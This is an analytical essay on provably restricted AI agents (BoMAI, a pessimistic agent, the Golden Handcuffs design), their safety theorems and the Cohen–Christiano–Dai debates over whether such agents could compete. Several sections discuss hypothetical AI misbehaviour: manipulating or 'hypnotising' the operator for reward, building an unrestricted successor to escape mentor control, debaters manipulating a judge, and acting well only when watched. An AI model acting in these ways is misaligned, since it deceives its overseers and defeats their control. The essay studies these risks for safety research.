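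A mentor also takes over at random times so that the agent can learn. When the agent is in control at step t, a mentor's turn begins with probability t^(-1/3) and lasts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. If there are several mentors, the agent picks one at random. Unlike the 2020 agent, this agent doesn't need a model of its mentor, but it follows the schedule even when it has nothing left to learn.

The random turns matter because a prior that makes an agent expect punishment can stop it from exploring. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI believe it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some fixed policy. An agent with that belief may never learn to act optimally. The mentor's turns give the agent the evidence it lacks, as deferral does for the 2020 agent.

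### Which events the penalty prevents

For an event E, let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell, for any history, whether E has just happened. Corollary 6 of the Golden Handcuffs design says that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

the agent never causes E until one of the mentors has caused it. C is a constant that doesn't depend on the event. Its value depends on the programming language used to define the prior, and the designers don't calculate it.

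The proof works much like the one with the twin. The agent's world-models include programs that behave like any other world-model until some condition is met, and then give −L forever. Each extra bit needed to write down the condition halves its prior probability, so L has to double for the threat to have the same effect.

The designers express this through stopping complexity, the length of the shortest program that reads the history from the beginning and halts exactly at the present moment. *Plain stopping time and conditional complexities revisited* (Andreev, Posobin and Shen, 2017) describes it as the amount of information needed to specify when to stop reading an infinite sequence. The moment when someone first presses a red button has a low stopping complexity, because "stop at the first press" is a short instruction. An arbitrary moment in the middle of a long routine usually has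 a higher one, because the program may have to spell out the step number. Low stopping complexity means that something easy to describe has just happened, which the agent treats as a warning. In a narrower setting, the agent in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help when its situation is too far from those it has already asked about, which requires a measure of distance. The Golden Handcuffs agent instead gets its measure of novelty from the prior.

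This guarantee is stronger than Theorem 11 because it has no probability of failure, covers events that take a program any finite time to recognise, and doesn't require the true environment to be among the agent's world-models. A larger L can also stop the agent from repeating an event that has already happened. If L is 1,000 times the minimum for some event, the agent can't cause that event until it has happened about 36 times, so a single slip by a mentor doesn't end the protection. But like Theorem 11, the corollary only restricts who takes the action that completes the event. It doesn't rule out the agent having set things up earlier.

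Protecting against events that take a longer program to recognise requires a much larger L. Even if C were zero, L = 1,024 would protect only against events that a 10-bit program can recognise, and 10 bits is little more than one typed character. A program of 100 characters has about 800 bits and would need an L of about 10^241. A programming language with a built-in command for recognising a human death would make the program much shorter, but somebody would have to build that command.

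The same corollary also implies a minimum amount of work for the mentor. "The agent has taken another step" is also a very simple event, and it happens for the t-th time at step t. Suppose the designers make L just large enough to protect against E, and that recognising E takes d more bits than recognising a step. By the corollary's general form, the agent can't choose an action at step t unless t × (log₂(t + 1))² exceeds 2^d, so a mentor makes every choice before then. This lasts about 1.2 billion steps for d = 40, which is five typed characters, and about 1.7 × 10^26 steps for d = 100.

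The unknown constant C cancels out of this calculation. Tighter bounds wouldn't remove the delay, because the ideal agent would behave this way too. It would do so because a program that gives −L from step t onwards is short when t is small, and the agent can rule it out only by running past step t. Designers could avoid the delay only by changing the prior or by accepting protection against fewer events.

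### How long the mentor stays in charge

The random turns add to the mentor's work. At step 1,000,000, a mentor turn has a 1% chance of starting whenever the agent is in control, so the agent acts for about 100 steps between turns on average. With γ = 0.99, each mentor turn lasts about 230 steps, so the mentor is in charge for 230 of every 330 steps, or about 70% of the time. The same calculation gives the following shares, which leave out safety deferrals.

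| Step | Chance that a turn begins | Length of turn, γ = 0.99 | Mentor's share, γ = 0.99 | Mentor's share, γ = 0.999 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^6 | 1% | 230 steps | 70% | 96% |
| 10^9 | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% | 78% |
| 10^12 | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% | 32% |

The last column shows that agents that plan further ahead need longer turns from the mentor. An agent with γ = 0.999 looks about ten times as far into the future as one with γ = 0.99, so the mentor's turns have to be ten times as long for the agent to see the results of the mentor's policy.

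For γ = 0.99, the designers' bound on exploration allows up to about 69 billion mentor steps in the first 10^12, or about 7% of them. A person who took one action a second for 2,000 hours a year would need about 9,600 years to complete that many. On this schedule, a human could mentor only an agent that takes few steps in total. Otherwise, the mentor would have to be a trusted program.

### How much lost reward the bound allows

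Theorem 1 compares the agent with its best mentor. At each step, the shortfall is how much more value that mentor would get by taking over from that point. As with BoMAI, the comparison starts from the current history, so damage already done doesn't count. This is how the theorem avoids the problem of traps. It limits the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over the first T steps. The limit has five terms, and with a large L the one that matters most in practice is

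4(L + 2)² × ln(1/w) × T^(2/3) / ε²,

where ε is the probability that the agent picks the best mentor when a random turn begins. With only one mentor, ε is 1.

Since T^(2/3) grows more slowly than T, the average squared shortfall goes to zero. The regret, which is the sum of the unsquared shortfalls, can't grow much faster than T^(5/6). This is an advance on the 2020 agent, for which Cohen and Hutter had no such rate.

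But a shortfall can't be greater than 1, so the sum of the squares can't be greater than T, whatever the agent does. The theorem therefore adds information only when its limit is below T. With L = 1,024, one mentor and w = 2^-100, the term above is about 292 million × T^(2/3). It stays above T until T^(1/3) reaches 292 million, after about 2.5 × 10^25 steps. At a million steps a second, this would take nearly 60 times the age of the universe.

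The threshold grows as the sixth power of L. Each extra bit in the description of an event requires L to double, which multiplies the threshold by about 64. Having ten mentors, each equally likely to be picked, would multiply the threshold by a million, although the agent would then be competing with the best of the ten.

These figures are upper bounds, so the agent may not need 10^25 steps to become useful. The proof adds up worst cases that may never occur together, and the agent could match its mentor long before it reaches the bound. The mentor's shares in the table, however, are how often an agent that followed the schedule would hand over control, because the schedule is part of the agent. But the designers chose the schedule to make the proof work. A team building a practical agent would tune it, and would then need a new proof or experiments to know what the tuned agent does. The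 designers report no experiments, though they say experiments will have to show whether the trade-off between performance and safety can be made acceptable for real tasks.

### From the theorems to a working agent

The safety guarantee is only as good as the mentors. If a mentor causes a bad event, the agent may cause it later. A mentor that is safe when working alone may also be less safe when it takes over halfway through something the agent or another mentor began. The designers say this needs study.

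They also describe how the agent might get around the restriction by building a successor that has no Golden Handcuffs. A mentor could then take control of the original agent but would have no power over the successor. Corollary 6 would help if a short program could recognise when the agent is building a successor, but a successor could be any code that goes on to act by itself, and it's hard to see how a short program could recognise them all.

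Nobody can run either agent exactly as defined. The 2020 agent is computable in principle if its world-models are, but it has to consider every sequence of actions and observations up to its planning horizon. In the forum post on Cohen and Hutter's agent, Cohen imagined replacing the search for the worst world-model with an adversary. The adversary would look for a simple world-model that fits past observations but in which the agent's plan would do badly. He also warned that people might never find a practical approximation that keeps the safety results.

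The Golden Handcuffs agent, like AIXI, can't be computed. Its designers hope that neural networks can stand in for the ideal predictor, since some recent work suggests that these networks approximate it. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, examined what this substitution would preserve. A planner chooses which of the network's predictions to rely on, so it may favor plans for which the predictions are too optimistic.

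An approximation of the ideal agent can make small errors and still defer when it should. For example, if the ideal agent's best plan is worth −1.3, an approximation that is off by less than 0.3 will still hand over control. Suwandi derived margins of this kind, but also found that they are hard to guarantee in rare situations, because training limits a network's average error. Guaranteeing the same accuracy after a history with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring requires an average error about a million times smaller, and Suwandi shows that this requirement is unavoidable. New situations tend to be improbable, so the guarantee is hardest to achieve where the agent most needs to defer. Suwandi also gives a counterexample in which getting the deferral decisions right isn't enough to avoid an unprecedented event, so a developer can't confirm that a practical agent keeps the guarantee about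 such events just by checking that it asks for help at the right moments.

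## The case that restricted agents could do valuable research

Michael Cohen, the first author of the papers on BoMAI and the 2020 pessimistic agent, expects such agents to do research that people couldn't do themselves. The theorems guarantee only mentor-level reward in the long run, and any claim beyond that rests on argument or guesswork. Mentor-level reward would be useful if the mentor were a leading scientist, because many machines could then work at that scientist's level. But Cohen mainly hopes that the agent would draw far better conclusions than its mentor, and that experts could find a way to work with it to obtain those conclusions.

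### Learning more from the same observations

Cohen and colleagues expect BoMAI to reach superhuman performance, though they label this speculation. Their reason is that, in the long run, BoMAI infers and plans as well as its observations allow. Those observations are of the kind people routinely make, and they suspect that no human comes close to learning everything such observations could teach.

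They use cancer as an example. They expect that if the operator gives BoMAI enough data relevant to understanding the disease, the agent will learn a world-model that predicts cancer accurately, including the effects of various treatments. It could then propose groundbreaking research even if its mentor wasn't particularly good at studying cancer.

Suppose there are 200 independent case reports, each 5% more likely if a hypothesis about a tumour is true than if it is false. A doctor would probably notice nothing in any one of them. But together they multiply the odds on the hypothesis by 1.05^200, or about 17,000, so an ideal reasoner who began with odds of 1 to 1,000 would end up about 95% sure. A statistician could do the same calculation after thinking of the hypothesis, while BoMAI would in effect do it for every hypothesis that a program can express.

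Theorem 4 doesn't establish any of this, as Cohen said in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. Christiano had asked why people with that much computation wouldn't just simulate a human and let the simulation think for a long time. Cohen replied that early in its life BoMAI would use only rough models of its environment and its mentor, which would take far less computation than an exact simulation. He expected the agent to far surpass human-level performance well before it could simulate anybody perfectly, because people reach that level with very rough ideas of how other people think, but this is a guess about a practical system that nobody has built.

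Cohen and Hutter rely on the same premise in their argument for a 99% pessimistic agent. If people already made nearly full use of their evidence, neither agent would have much room to improve on them.

### How an expert would work with the agent

Since BoMAI earns its reward by convincing people, Cohen's method is meant to make those people harder to fool each time. The method, as pieced together from the 2019 paper and the forum discussion, has four steps.

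1. An eminent cancer researcher goes into the room and asks for a research proposal, gives the agent a reward, and leaves.
2. The researcher tests the proposal. It might be worthless, however plausible it seemed, but the researcher has then learned something about a path that fails.
3. The researcher goes back in, perhaps with colleagues, and asks for another proposal. They judge this one with a better understanding of the problem.
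4. In the next episode, they ask for the best argument that the new proposal will fail. If the agent convinces them, they become still better at judging the proposal after that.

The fourth step takes far fewer resources than the second, because it requires a conversation instead of an experiment. It also benefits from the agent's short episodes. BoMAI has already received its reward for the proposal and can't lose it, so it has no reason to judge its own work leniently, whereas a human adviser might defend last week's advice to protect a reputation.

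Cohen thought that repeating the process would probably produce a correct idea eventually, because each new idea has to seem plausible to a researcher who has learned from the earlier failures. Suppose that at first only 1 in 100 of the ideas that would convince the researcher is sound, and that the agent is equally likely to propose any of them. Suppose also that each failed test teaches the researcher to recognise half of the remaining unsound ideas. After seven failures, fewer than one unsound idea remains for each sound one, and the next proposal has a 56% chance of being sound. The conclusion depends entirely on how much people learn from each failure, and each round takes as long as its test, which in medicine may be years.

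When a commenter asked what he would do with such an agent today, Cohen said he would also ask it how to make a safe unbounded AGI, meaning a generally intelligent system without BoMAI's restrictions. In the next episode, he would ask it why that answer would fail. If this worked, the restricted agent would need to do only one job well, and people could then build something better with its help.

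This plan has to rely on critiques more than cancer research does, because testing a faulty design for an unrestricted agent could itself be a disaster. Each critique is also written to persuade, so someone would have to ask for a reply to it, then a reply to that reply, and the number of possible exchanges grows exponentially. Cohen accepted this, but still expected the operator to get better at thinking about AI safety and to start dismissing bad reasoning more readily than good reasoning. From then on, correct reasoning would be a good way for the agent to seem convincing.

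Some tasks don't need a human judge. Cohen's example is an automated system that reads the agent's text as a sequence of amino acids, makes the corresponding protein, measures some feature of the protein's behaviour, and bases the reward on the measurement. The agent then has to specify a protein that scores well, and persuasive writing doesn't help. But the laboratory has to be inside the sealed room, and Cohen noted that the example makes it more important to check that the room is impermeable.

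### Why failure would be tolerable

Cohen doesn't claim that the first version of this method would work, but he argues that it doesn't have to, because a boxed agent that fails only gives bad answers. Designers can find out what went wrong, change the set-up and try again, as they do with current AI systems. Cohen and colleagues call this "tinkering", and they say it isn't a viable response to failures that threaten everyone's existence, since there might be nobody left to make the correction.

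Cohen cares much more about whether a failure is survivable than about whether the first attempt succeeds, and a calculation with invented percentages shows why. Suppose each new version of the set-up has an independent 10% chance of making the agent useful. After 20 versions, the chance that at least one has worked is 88%. But if each attempt with an unrestricted agent carries an independent 10% chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of getting through 20 attempts without one is only 12%.

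Cohen made the argument most plainly in a 2020 forum post, *The “AI Debate” Debate*. People had objected that human judges couldn't assess arguments far above their own level. Cohen replied that he didn't know whether they could, but that designers could try different ways of judging "until it works, or until we give up." He saw no need to settle the question in advance if running the system wasn't dangerous. A commenter pointed out that researchers have to choose between approaches now, so they need to know whether each one is likely to be useful as well as safe. Cohen accepted this point.

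In the same post, Cohen explained why the sealed room matters for tinkering. He considered a chatbot whose operator can freely act on its advice. He was fairly sure that it would never make an existentially dangerous argument if it planned only for the operator's next reply, but if it could print just one word per reply, it would also be useless. If it planned far enough ahead, it might persuade the operator to run code that took over the world. Designers could start with a very short horizon and lengthen it until the chatbot just began to do useful work, which he called the tiptoe approach. But the chatbot might become dangerous before it became useful, and both thresholds might vary with the topic. Cohen argued that sealing the operator in would remove the need to tiptoe, so designers could let conversations run longer and look for better ways of judging them while the system was running.

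In the forum discussion of BoMAI, commenters worried that the agent would find it easier to manipulate its operator than to solve the problem. Cohen expected manipulation to be fairly hard compared with other tasks, but he also suggested dividing the room in half. A second operator would watch the first for signs of hypnosis, or of any attempt to communicate, and could only end the episode. In another version, the second operator could set the rewards for the whole episode to zero. Cohen relied less on either idea working the first time than on the designers being free to keep changing the set-up.

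All of this assumes that the agent's failures are harmless. Theorem 5 covers only the agent's long-run incentives, so the tinkering argument is plausible but unproved. One commenter objected that repeated attempts would give a dangerously persuasive idea more chances to reach the outside world.

Tinkering also takes time, and rivals might catch up. In 2020 Cohen thought the top one or two teams would probably have dangerous AGI for at least a few months, and maybe more than a year, before anyone else had anything close. He became less confident of this after commenters disagreed. He also wrote that if a chatbot had to match unsafe competitors before people could use it to save the world, he would find other approaches more appealing, such as conservative or impact-limiting agents. So he argues only that a boxed agent could be useful enough if its developers had a lead over other teams.

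### Rewarding the agent for better predictions

Designers could also change what earns the reward. Cohen's original idea was to reward the agent for improving the operator's predictions. He left this out of the first paper to keep the design simple. Cohen and colleagues included a later form of the idea, a variant scored by forecasts, in the 2021 paper.

As Cohen recalled the idea in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, the operator asks a question and reads the agent's answer. Before leaving the room, the operator must then answer a randomly drawn prediction question, such as whether a certain chemical change to a protein would suppress another molecule's activity. People later run the test, score the prediction, and convert the score into a reward for the agent. As in the later variant, the agent assumes that it can't influence the correct answer.

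Under this scheme, a convincing falsehood lowers the agent's reward. With the logarithmic score, if the agent persuades an operator to assign 90% probability to something that doesn't happen, the operator scores about −2.3, compared with about −0.1 for assigning it 10%. The agent therefore has a reason to tell operators things that are true and easy to understand.

Cohen saw two ways a simple version would go wrong. If the score only counted correct yes-or-no answers, the agent could tell the operator to always predict that a treatment will fail, since most do. Suppose 5% of treatments work, and the agent has information that puts one treatment's chance at 40%. The best yes-or-no answer is still "no", so sharing that information would not raise the agent's score. A logarithmic score rewards sharing it. For treatments with a true chance of 40%, an operator who forecasts 40% scores about −0.7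 on average, while one who forecasts 5% scores about −1.2.

The agent might also ignore the operator's question. If asked which approaches might cure cancer, it could reply that the operator has bigger gaps in economics and offer a few economic principles, because these would help the operator more with the random prediction questions that follow. Cohen suggested choosing the prediction questions partly based on what the operator had asked, which would make a relevant answer more likely but would not guarantee one.

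He described the scheme from memory and said he didn't want to convey much confidence in it. But unlike trial and error with human judges, it changes the agent's incentive, so that the agent benefits from informing the operator instead of merely impressing them. It works best for research that people can break down into questions whose answers they can check later.

### The mentor's time and better approximations

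Cohen and colleagues raise the objection that BoMAI is a strange way to make an intelligent machine, because a human mentor is part of it, and they give three answers.

First, many copies of the agent could share one mentor. For example, once the chance that a copy hands an episode to the mentor has fallen to 0.1%, 1,000 copies running at the same time would need one mentor on average. Theorem 1 guarantees that the chance will eventually fall that low, but not how soon.

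Developers could also dismiss the mentor once the agent was good enough. Theorem 4 guarantees that the agent will reach that point, but only if mentor-level reward is good enough for the developers. The third answer is that a mentor's salary is a small price to pay if the agent is as far ahead of people as the authors expect. This is reasonable if they are right, but their expectation is speculative.

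The last argument concerns computation. Cohen and Hutter admit that their agent's generality makes it intractable, but they expect this to improve as researchers discover good heuristics for Bayesian reasoning, writing that "that rising tide will lift this boat." AIXI is a precedent, since it inspired Veness and colleagues to build a working approximation in 2011. Cohen described BoMAI as basically an ordinary reinforcement learner with a weird prior, so he saw no reason why it couldn't use the same practical methods as other agents, and he thought its ceiling was "quite high". This argument suggests that restricted agents could become practical, but it doesn't show that they would catch up with unrestricted agents, because better approximations would help those too.

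Cohen also co-authored *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025), which proposes a restricted system for science, called "Scientist AI", as a safer path than the generalist agents that leading companies are trying to build. Unlike BoMAI, which is an agent that pursues reward inside a sealed room, Scientist AI is not supposed to be an agent. It is meant to explain observations and answer questions with explicit uncertainty, without pursuing goals in the world.

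## The case that they would fall short of unrestricted agents

Cohen's most probing critics were Christiano and Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment. Both commented on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* in 2019, and Christiano returned to the subject in 2020. Dai granted that an agent with no goals outside its room would be much less risky than one with such goals. But he and Christiano doubted that its answers would be good, and Christiano didn't think people who relied on them could keep up with people whose AI had fewer restrictions.

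### Long-run guarantees and computation

Christiano asked under what assumptions about AI capabilities and competition anyone would want to use BoMAI. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and he argued that anyone who analyses safety in the long run should analyse competitiveness in the long run too. Otherwise a design might become safe only because it had become too slow or expensive to be worth running. For example, an agent that handed every decision to its mentor after its first million episodes would be safe in the long run, but only because it had stopped doing anything. Its safety theorem would not cover the first million episodes, which are the ones people care about.

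Cohen agreed with the principle, but he didn't think BoMAI's safety depended on its becoming uncompetitive. This is less clear for the later version of the design, which penalizes memory, because a smaller β makes safety more certain but also weakens the limit on how much work the mentor must do. Nobody has proved that BoMAI can be very probably safe while needing little work from the mentor.

Cohen expected BoMAI to be much more useful per unit of computation than a simulated human with a long time to think. Christiano replied that this depended on how long the human had. He pointed to HCH, his idealised scheme in which a person answers a question with the help of simulated copies of themselves, who can each consult further copies.

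He then compared this with BoMAI's exhaustive planner. By his count, it needs about 2^(episode length) evaluations of the world-model, or about 10^30 for an episode of 100 steps. An accurate world-model has to simulate the operator, so each evaluation might take roughly as much computation as simulating a person. Christiano bet that BoMAI wouldn't be smarter than a group of 2^(episode length) humans. The humans could match BoMAI by checking one plan each, but they would probably find a cleverer approach.

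Cohen answered that he obviously hadn't solved how to make general intelligence tractable, and that the question was whether his framework could become competitive. He expected to replace the exhaustive search with something that needed less computation. He thought the most likely way for such a planner to break the safety result was by letting in "optimization daemons", processes that arise inside a search and pursue goals of their own. Christiano was sympathetic, but would have started from an explicit assumption about what a practical planner can do, then shown how to use any planner that satisfied it.

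This objection also applies to unrestricted agents. AIXI considers every plan too, over a much longer horizon, so short episodes save computation. Christiano compared BoMAI with a crowd of simulated people, and an unrestricted agent with an exhaustive planner would also do badly in that comparison. The objection does weaken the ideal agent's performance as evidence that a practical one would be competitive. Once restricted and unrestricted agents both use approximations, their relative performance depends on how much each approximation loses, and neither Cohen nor Christiano had evidence about that.

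### Answers that look good

Christiano was more concerned that, because the operator decides the reward, people would get "answers that look good to a human" instead of answers that are actually good.

The problem can get worse as the agent gets more capable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 10,000 possible proposals. The operator would give a reward of 0.9 to each of 1,000 sound ones, 0.95 to each of five that are worthless but very appealing, and less than 0.9 to each of the rest. Of the proposals it considers, the agent offers the one that would earn the most. If it can think of only 20, drawn at random, it will offer a sound one about 87% of the time. If it considers all 10,000, it will always offer one of the worthless five.

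Christiano expected to be left behind quickly if he relied on such a system in a complicated world, among people with "more liberal AI advisors helping them do crazy stuff". Suppose a rival company's agent can run its own trials and earn its reward from the results a month later. That agent learns which ideas work, rather than which ones its operator likes, as the boxed agent does. Even if the operator brings test results back into the room, the boxed agent won't give up reward now to do well in next month's trial.

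This comparison assumes that the rival earns its reward from results. An unrestricted agent that people reward for pleasing them has the same fault as BoMAI. And a boxed agent can earn its reward from results too, if a machine inside the room can produce them before the episode ends, as in Cohen's protein example. So the objection has most force for work whose results arrive slowly and that people find hard to judge in the meantime. Unfortunately, that describes cancer research and alignment research, the two jobs Cohen most wanted the agent to do. (The rival has a problem of its own, which is that an agent rewarded for results in the outside world has a reason to hijack that reward.)

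A sceptical operator doesn't solve the problem either. Christiano describes an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. People can either approve the design and see what happens, or reject everything they don't understand and permanently give up much of what the AI could do for them.

Dai made the same objection because the agent seemed limited to questions whose answers an operator can evaluate within an episode, before leaving the room. He also gave the earlier example of the medical symptoms, where the true answer would end the episode and the reward.

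Cohen conceded that he had been "a bit sloppy" in claiming that the agent would do whatever task people wanted. Dai later suggested a partial fix, letting the operator enter one total reward at any time instead of a reward at every step. Cohen agreed this was possible. The agent would then have no reason to keep the operator in the room, but it would still aim for the answer that most impressed the operator.

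Dai also mentioned that episodes could be very long, with several people in the room to judge the answer together. That would help with the judging, but it would make the other problems worse. If the agent has two possible outputs at each step, adding ten steps to an episode multiplies the number of plans by about 1,000. A longer episode would also give the agent more time to influence the people judging it.

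Cohen's main reply was that once an agent is safe, people can keep changing the setup until convincing answers resemble good ones. He acknowledged that he and Dai "never quite reached an agreement about this". His other replies were the scheme that rewards the agent for improving the operator's predictions and a version with two competing agents. The two-agent version came out of his attempt to answer Dai's next objection.

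### Checking one answer with another

Dai objected that Cohen's plan of asking for a safe AI design in one episode and a criticism of it in the next would leave the operator searching an exponentially large tree of arguments by hand. Every criticism would need checking too, and whenever the operator established that an answer was bad, they would have to ask for a replacement and start again from there.

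Suppose each statement faces three serious objections, each of which faces three more, for five rounds. The operator then has 363 statements to go through, each in its own episode. With ten rounds there are about 89,000. Some branches would be easy to dismiss, so these figures are close to a worst case, but an operator who dismisses a branch too quickly may miss the one objection that matters.

AI safety via debate is meant to avoid this search, because each debater picks the objection most likely to win. The human judge follows one path through the tree, so ten rounds require ten statements instead of 89,000.

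Cohen first proposed staging a debate in the sealed room between two copies of BoMAI, with one agent's reward equal to one minus the other's. Dai doubted that this would work, because each copy would have to simulate the other, which is impossible. Cohen withdrew the idea and suggested that each agent model the room as responding to a pair of statements, its own and its opponent's, and plan as if the opponent will always make the most inconvenient reply. Dai thought this should work as a design, but he found it hard to predict what would happen when two superintelligent systems competed for a human judge's approval.

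He was particularly worried that a debater about to lose could claim that its opponent is manipulating the judge's mind and that reading one more word would be dangerous. The judge should stop reading if the claim is true, but doing so would silence the honest side if it's false.

Cohen suggested that the judge always stop reading but give the accuser only a 25% chance of winning. Dai replied that an agent that manipulated the judge would then win 75% of the time even when its opponent caught it. Both sides would have a reason to manipulate the judge, and the debate might become a race to do it first.

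Cohen relied on what he took to be the main claim behind debate, that it is harder to mystify a judge than to expose someone else's attempt. If so, the judge can require the accuser to explain the trick rather than ask to end the conversation. Dai compared this with computer security, where some programs have a flaw that lets an attacker take control by sending the right message. If human judges have any flaw like that, the other debater's explanation will come too late. Dai asked why anyone should believe that judges have no such flaw, and Cohen had little to add.

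Dai suggested that the operator might have many blind spots and that the debate might turn into a search for them, whereas Cohen hoped that practice would make the operator harder to fool. Dai didn't know how to tell which would happen without a superintelligent AI to test.

More recent work on debate still depends on a suitable judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) lists good human input among the conditions for debate to work. It also requires a solution to "obfuscated arguments", which are so long and tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the mistake in them. Experiments can test how well people judge research, but Cohen and Dai had no such results to cite.

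### Manipulating the operator

If the reward depends on the operator's opinion, the agent can earn it by changing the operator instead of improving the answer. Cohen asked Dai how likely it was that something like hypnosis would be the best way for the agent to get reward. Dai said above 90%, if the conversation and the individual answers were long enough. By something like hypnosis, he mainly meant giving the operator a world view that makes them want to be generous to the agent, or a series of answers that feel so insightful that the operator keeps asking for more.

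Manipulating the operator would be a loss even if it harmed nobody, because the agent would be using its ability to influence the operator instead of to do the research. Dai noted that shorter answers and fewer exchanges could make the system safer. They would also leave less room to explain a complicated proposal, so preventing manipulation this way would make the advice less useful.

Dai also argued that Cohen's method of repeated repair could be dangerous. Suppose there are many ways to manipulate an operator, and a few of them would be catastrophic for the world. Designers who block each form of manipulation they see and try again until they get a useful answer run the risk of catastrophe with every version, rather than only once, as they would if they switched to a different kind of system after first seeing manipulation.

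The size of this risk depends on what fraction of the forms of manipulation are catastrophic. If 1 in 100 are, and 20 successive versions of the agent each manipulate the operator in a new way, there is about an 18% chance that at least one does so catastrophically. Repeated attempts with an unrestricted agent look so dangerous for the same reason, though the risk per attempt is higher there. The repairs might also make the remaining forms worse on average, because designers can only block manipulation that they notice. Dai didn't make this argument, and it would need evidence that subtle manipulation is more harmful than the obvious kind.

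Cohen said Dai's argument about repairs didn't seem right to him. He accepted that the agent might face some pressure to make its operator devoted to it. But he argued that a devoted operator is still one person, that most people with unusual motives can't take over the world, and that the agent would have no reason to teach the operator how. He thought one should expect surprising outcomes only when a powerful agent is trying to bring them about.

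But Dai worried that the operator would spread a harmful idea, which doesn't require taking over anything. He thought humanity's long-term future might depend on getting difficult moral and philosophical questions right, so a mistake that spread widely enough could do permanent damage.

In reply, Cohen defined the disaster more narrowly, as an idea that spreads so well that enough powerful people become committed to absurd values and the future falls far short of what it could have been. He thought history might help estimate how surprising this would be, and said that Christianity was neither contagious enough nor incompatible enough with a good future to count as an example. He and Dai agreed that a superintelligence could probably cause such a disaster if it tried, but disagreed about how likely an agent would be to cause one by accident while trying to please one person in a sealed room.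 Cohen suggested that others might weigh in, and the exchange ended without agreement on this point.

Cohen's answer is stronger for a single conversation than for a widely used product. An agent that wins one operator's devotion is unlikely to produce, by accident, an idea that also conquers the world. But to compete with unrestricted systems across the economy, thousands of boxed agents would have to work with thousands of operators, which would create far more chances for such an accident.

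### Whether safety helps without a lead

In *The "AI Debate" Debate*, Christiano responded to Cohen's case for sealing the debaters and their judge in a room. He wrote that if your AI could easily kill you to win a debate, somebody else's AI had probably already killed you to take your money, and society had fallen apart long before that. On this argument, a safe but uncompetitive AI would matter mostly if one developer had a very large lead or if AI capabilities advanced extremely fast.

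His conclusion needs four premises:

1. A developer's AI has become able to kill people easily.
2. The developer has no large lead, so other people already have AI that is about as capable.
3. Some of those people run their AI without effective restrictions, and somebody uses it to harm others or lets it do so.
4. Nobody can defend themselves against it.

If all four claims are true, a sealed room protects its developer from one dangerous AI while others remain unconfined. If the second is false, the room is valuable for as long as the lead lasts.

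Cohen thought Christiano's argument proved too much. If society learned to build superhuman prediction algorithms, safety researchers would want to put one into a safe agent. But by Christiano's reasoning, Cohen said, somebody would already have put it into an unsafe one, so no safe design would have any hope as prediction kept improving. In Cohen's view, the whole point of safety research is to find ways to use algorithms that are powerful enough to kill people without being killed by them.

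This only partly answers Christiano, who wasn't claiming that unsafe agents always come first. He also wrote that honest answers have to be competitive with what a malicious agent can do, because people could then use them to stop malicious agents from causing trouble. His argument applies only to safe designs that are much weaker than their rivals, since a safe design that kept up would make the fourth premise false. BoMAI might well be one of the weaker designs.

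Christiano defended the fourth premise by saying that people who can't protect themselves from an AI in their own laboratory, under conditions they carefully control, probably couldn't protect themselves from one out in the world. Cohen pointed out that the dangerous debater they had been discussing wasn't under careful control, since it had an arbitrarily long horizon and no sealed room. He thought a chatbot planning a million of the operator's replies ahead would very likely take over the world, and he wouldn't rule it out at a thousand. A developer with some lead over other projects could have an AI that would be deadly without careful controls but safe with them, before anyone else had an AI to match it.

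Cohen was right about this, and his reply shows how much the argument depends on the second premise. The third premise is also open to doubt, because other developers don't want their own AI to kill them either and might build sealed rooms too, though Christiano thought at least one of them probably wouldn't.

A lead is useful only if the boxed agent can finish an important job before the lead runs out. In the earlier example, a cancer researcher learns to recognise half of the remaining unsound ideas after each failed test. If each test takes two months, a nine-month lead allows four tests, and the chance that at least one of the four ideas is sound is about 14%. A two-year lead would allow twelve tests, and success would be very likely. The figures are invented, but they show how even a substantial lead can be too short when research is slow.

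Christiano also made an argument that would apply even if there were only one AI project on Earth. An AI might behave well during training only because it expects people to be watching. To catch this, he thought, developers need an overseer that they can trust and that is capable enough to understand what the AI is doing. An overseer much weaker than the AI can't do that. Cohen answered in *The “AI Debate” Debate* that two parts of one system can be competitive with each other without being competitive with other projects. The reply was that developers would then have to hold back the more capable part so that it didn't overpower its overseer, and that it wasn't clear how to keep that arrangement stable.

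Cohen didn't trust a balance between rivals to keep people safe. He compared it to two equally good basketball players shooting at the same hoop from opposite sides, where their balls have to collide above it every time to stop either from scoring. He thought one of them would eventually score. He preferred an agent with no inclination to seize power, which wouldn't need an equally capable overseer to restrain it.

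The rest of the exchange was about how large a lead to expect. Cohen named DeepMind, OpenAI, the United States and China as the front runners, and thought the next best project was far behind the best of them. He first wrote that when the top one or two teams had AI powerful enough to kill everyone, nobody else would have anything more valuable than a worker on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Commenters objected that the software behind Google Search was already more valuable than that.

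Cohen corrected "valuable" to "better at killing". When asked about autonomous weapons, he narrowed this to killing that the AI has to hide because its operator or the state would punish it. A language model that could incite violence while keeping plausible deniability would count, but he suspected that many unskilled workers would be better at this than any model available outside the leading group.

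By this point he was defending a lead in one dangerous ability. One commenter said Christiano usually had a different problem in mind, which was that people wouldn't accept the cost of safety because unaligned AI would still be very good at making them money, at least in the short term. Another expected that many people would have systems worth much more than a Mechanical Turk worker before any AGI could beat a human in a fistfight. A developer could therefore be a year ahead in the ability to do hidden harm and still face rivals with very profitable products.

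Cohen became less confident after the comment about the fistfight. He now considered two situations plausible, one where the leading teams are far ahead and one where capable AI is already widespread. He suggested that researchers make a separate plan for each, so that critics could judge each plan against the situation it was made for.

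## Can an operator tell good research from convincing research?

Christiano and Dai object that a boxed agent would give its operator whatever sounded convincing. This objection is weakest for tasks whose results a program or an experiment can grade reliably. How much valuable research a boxed agent could do therefore depends heavily on how much research can be checked before the door opens, and on how well people judge the rest.

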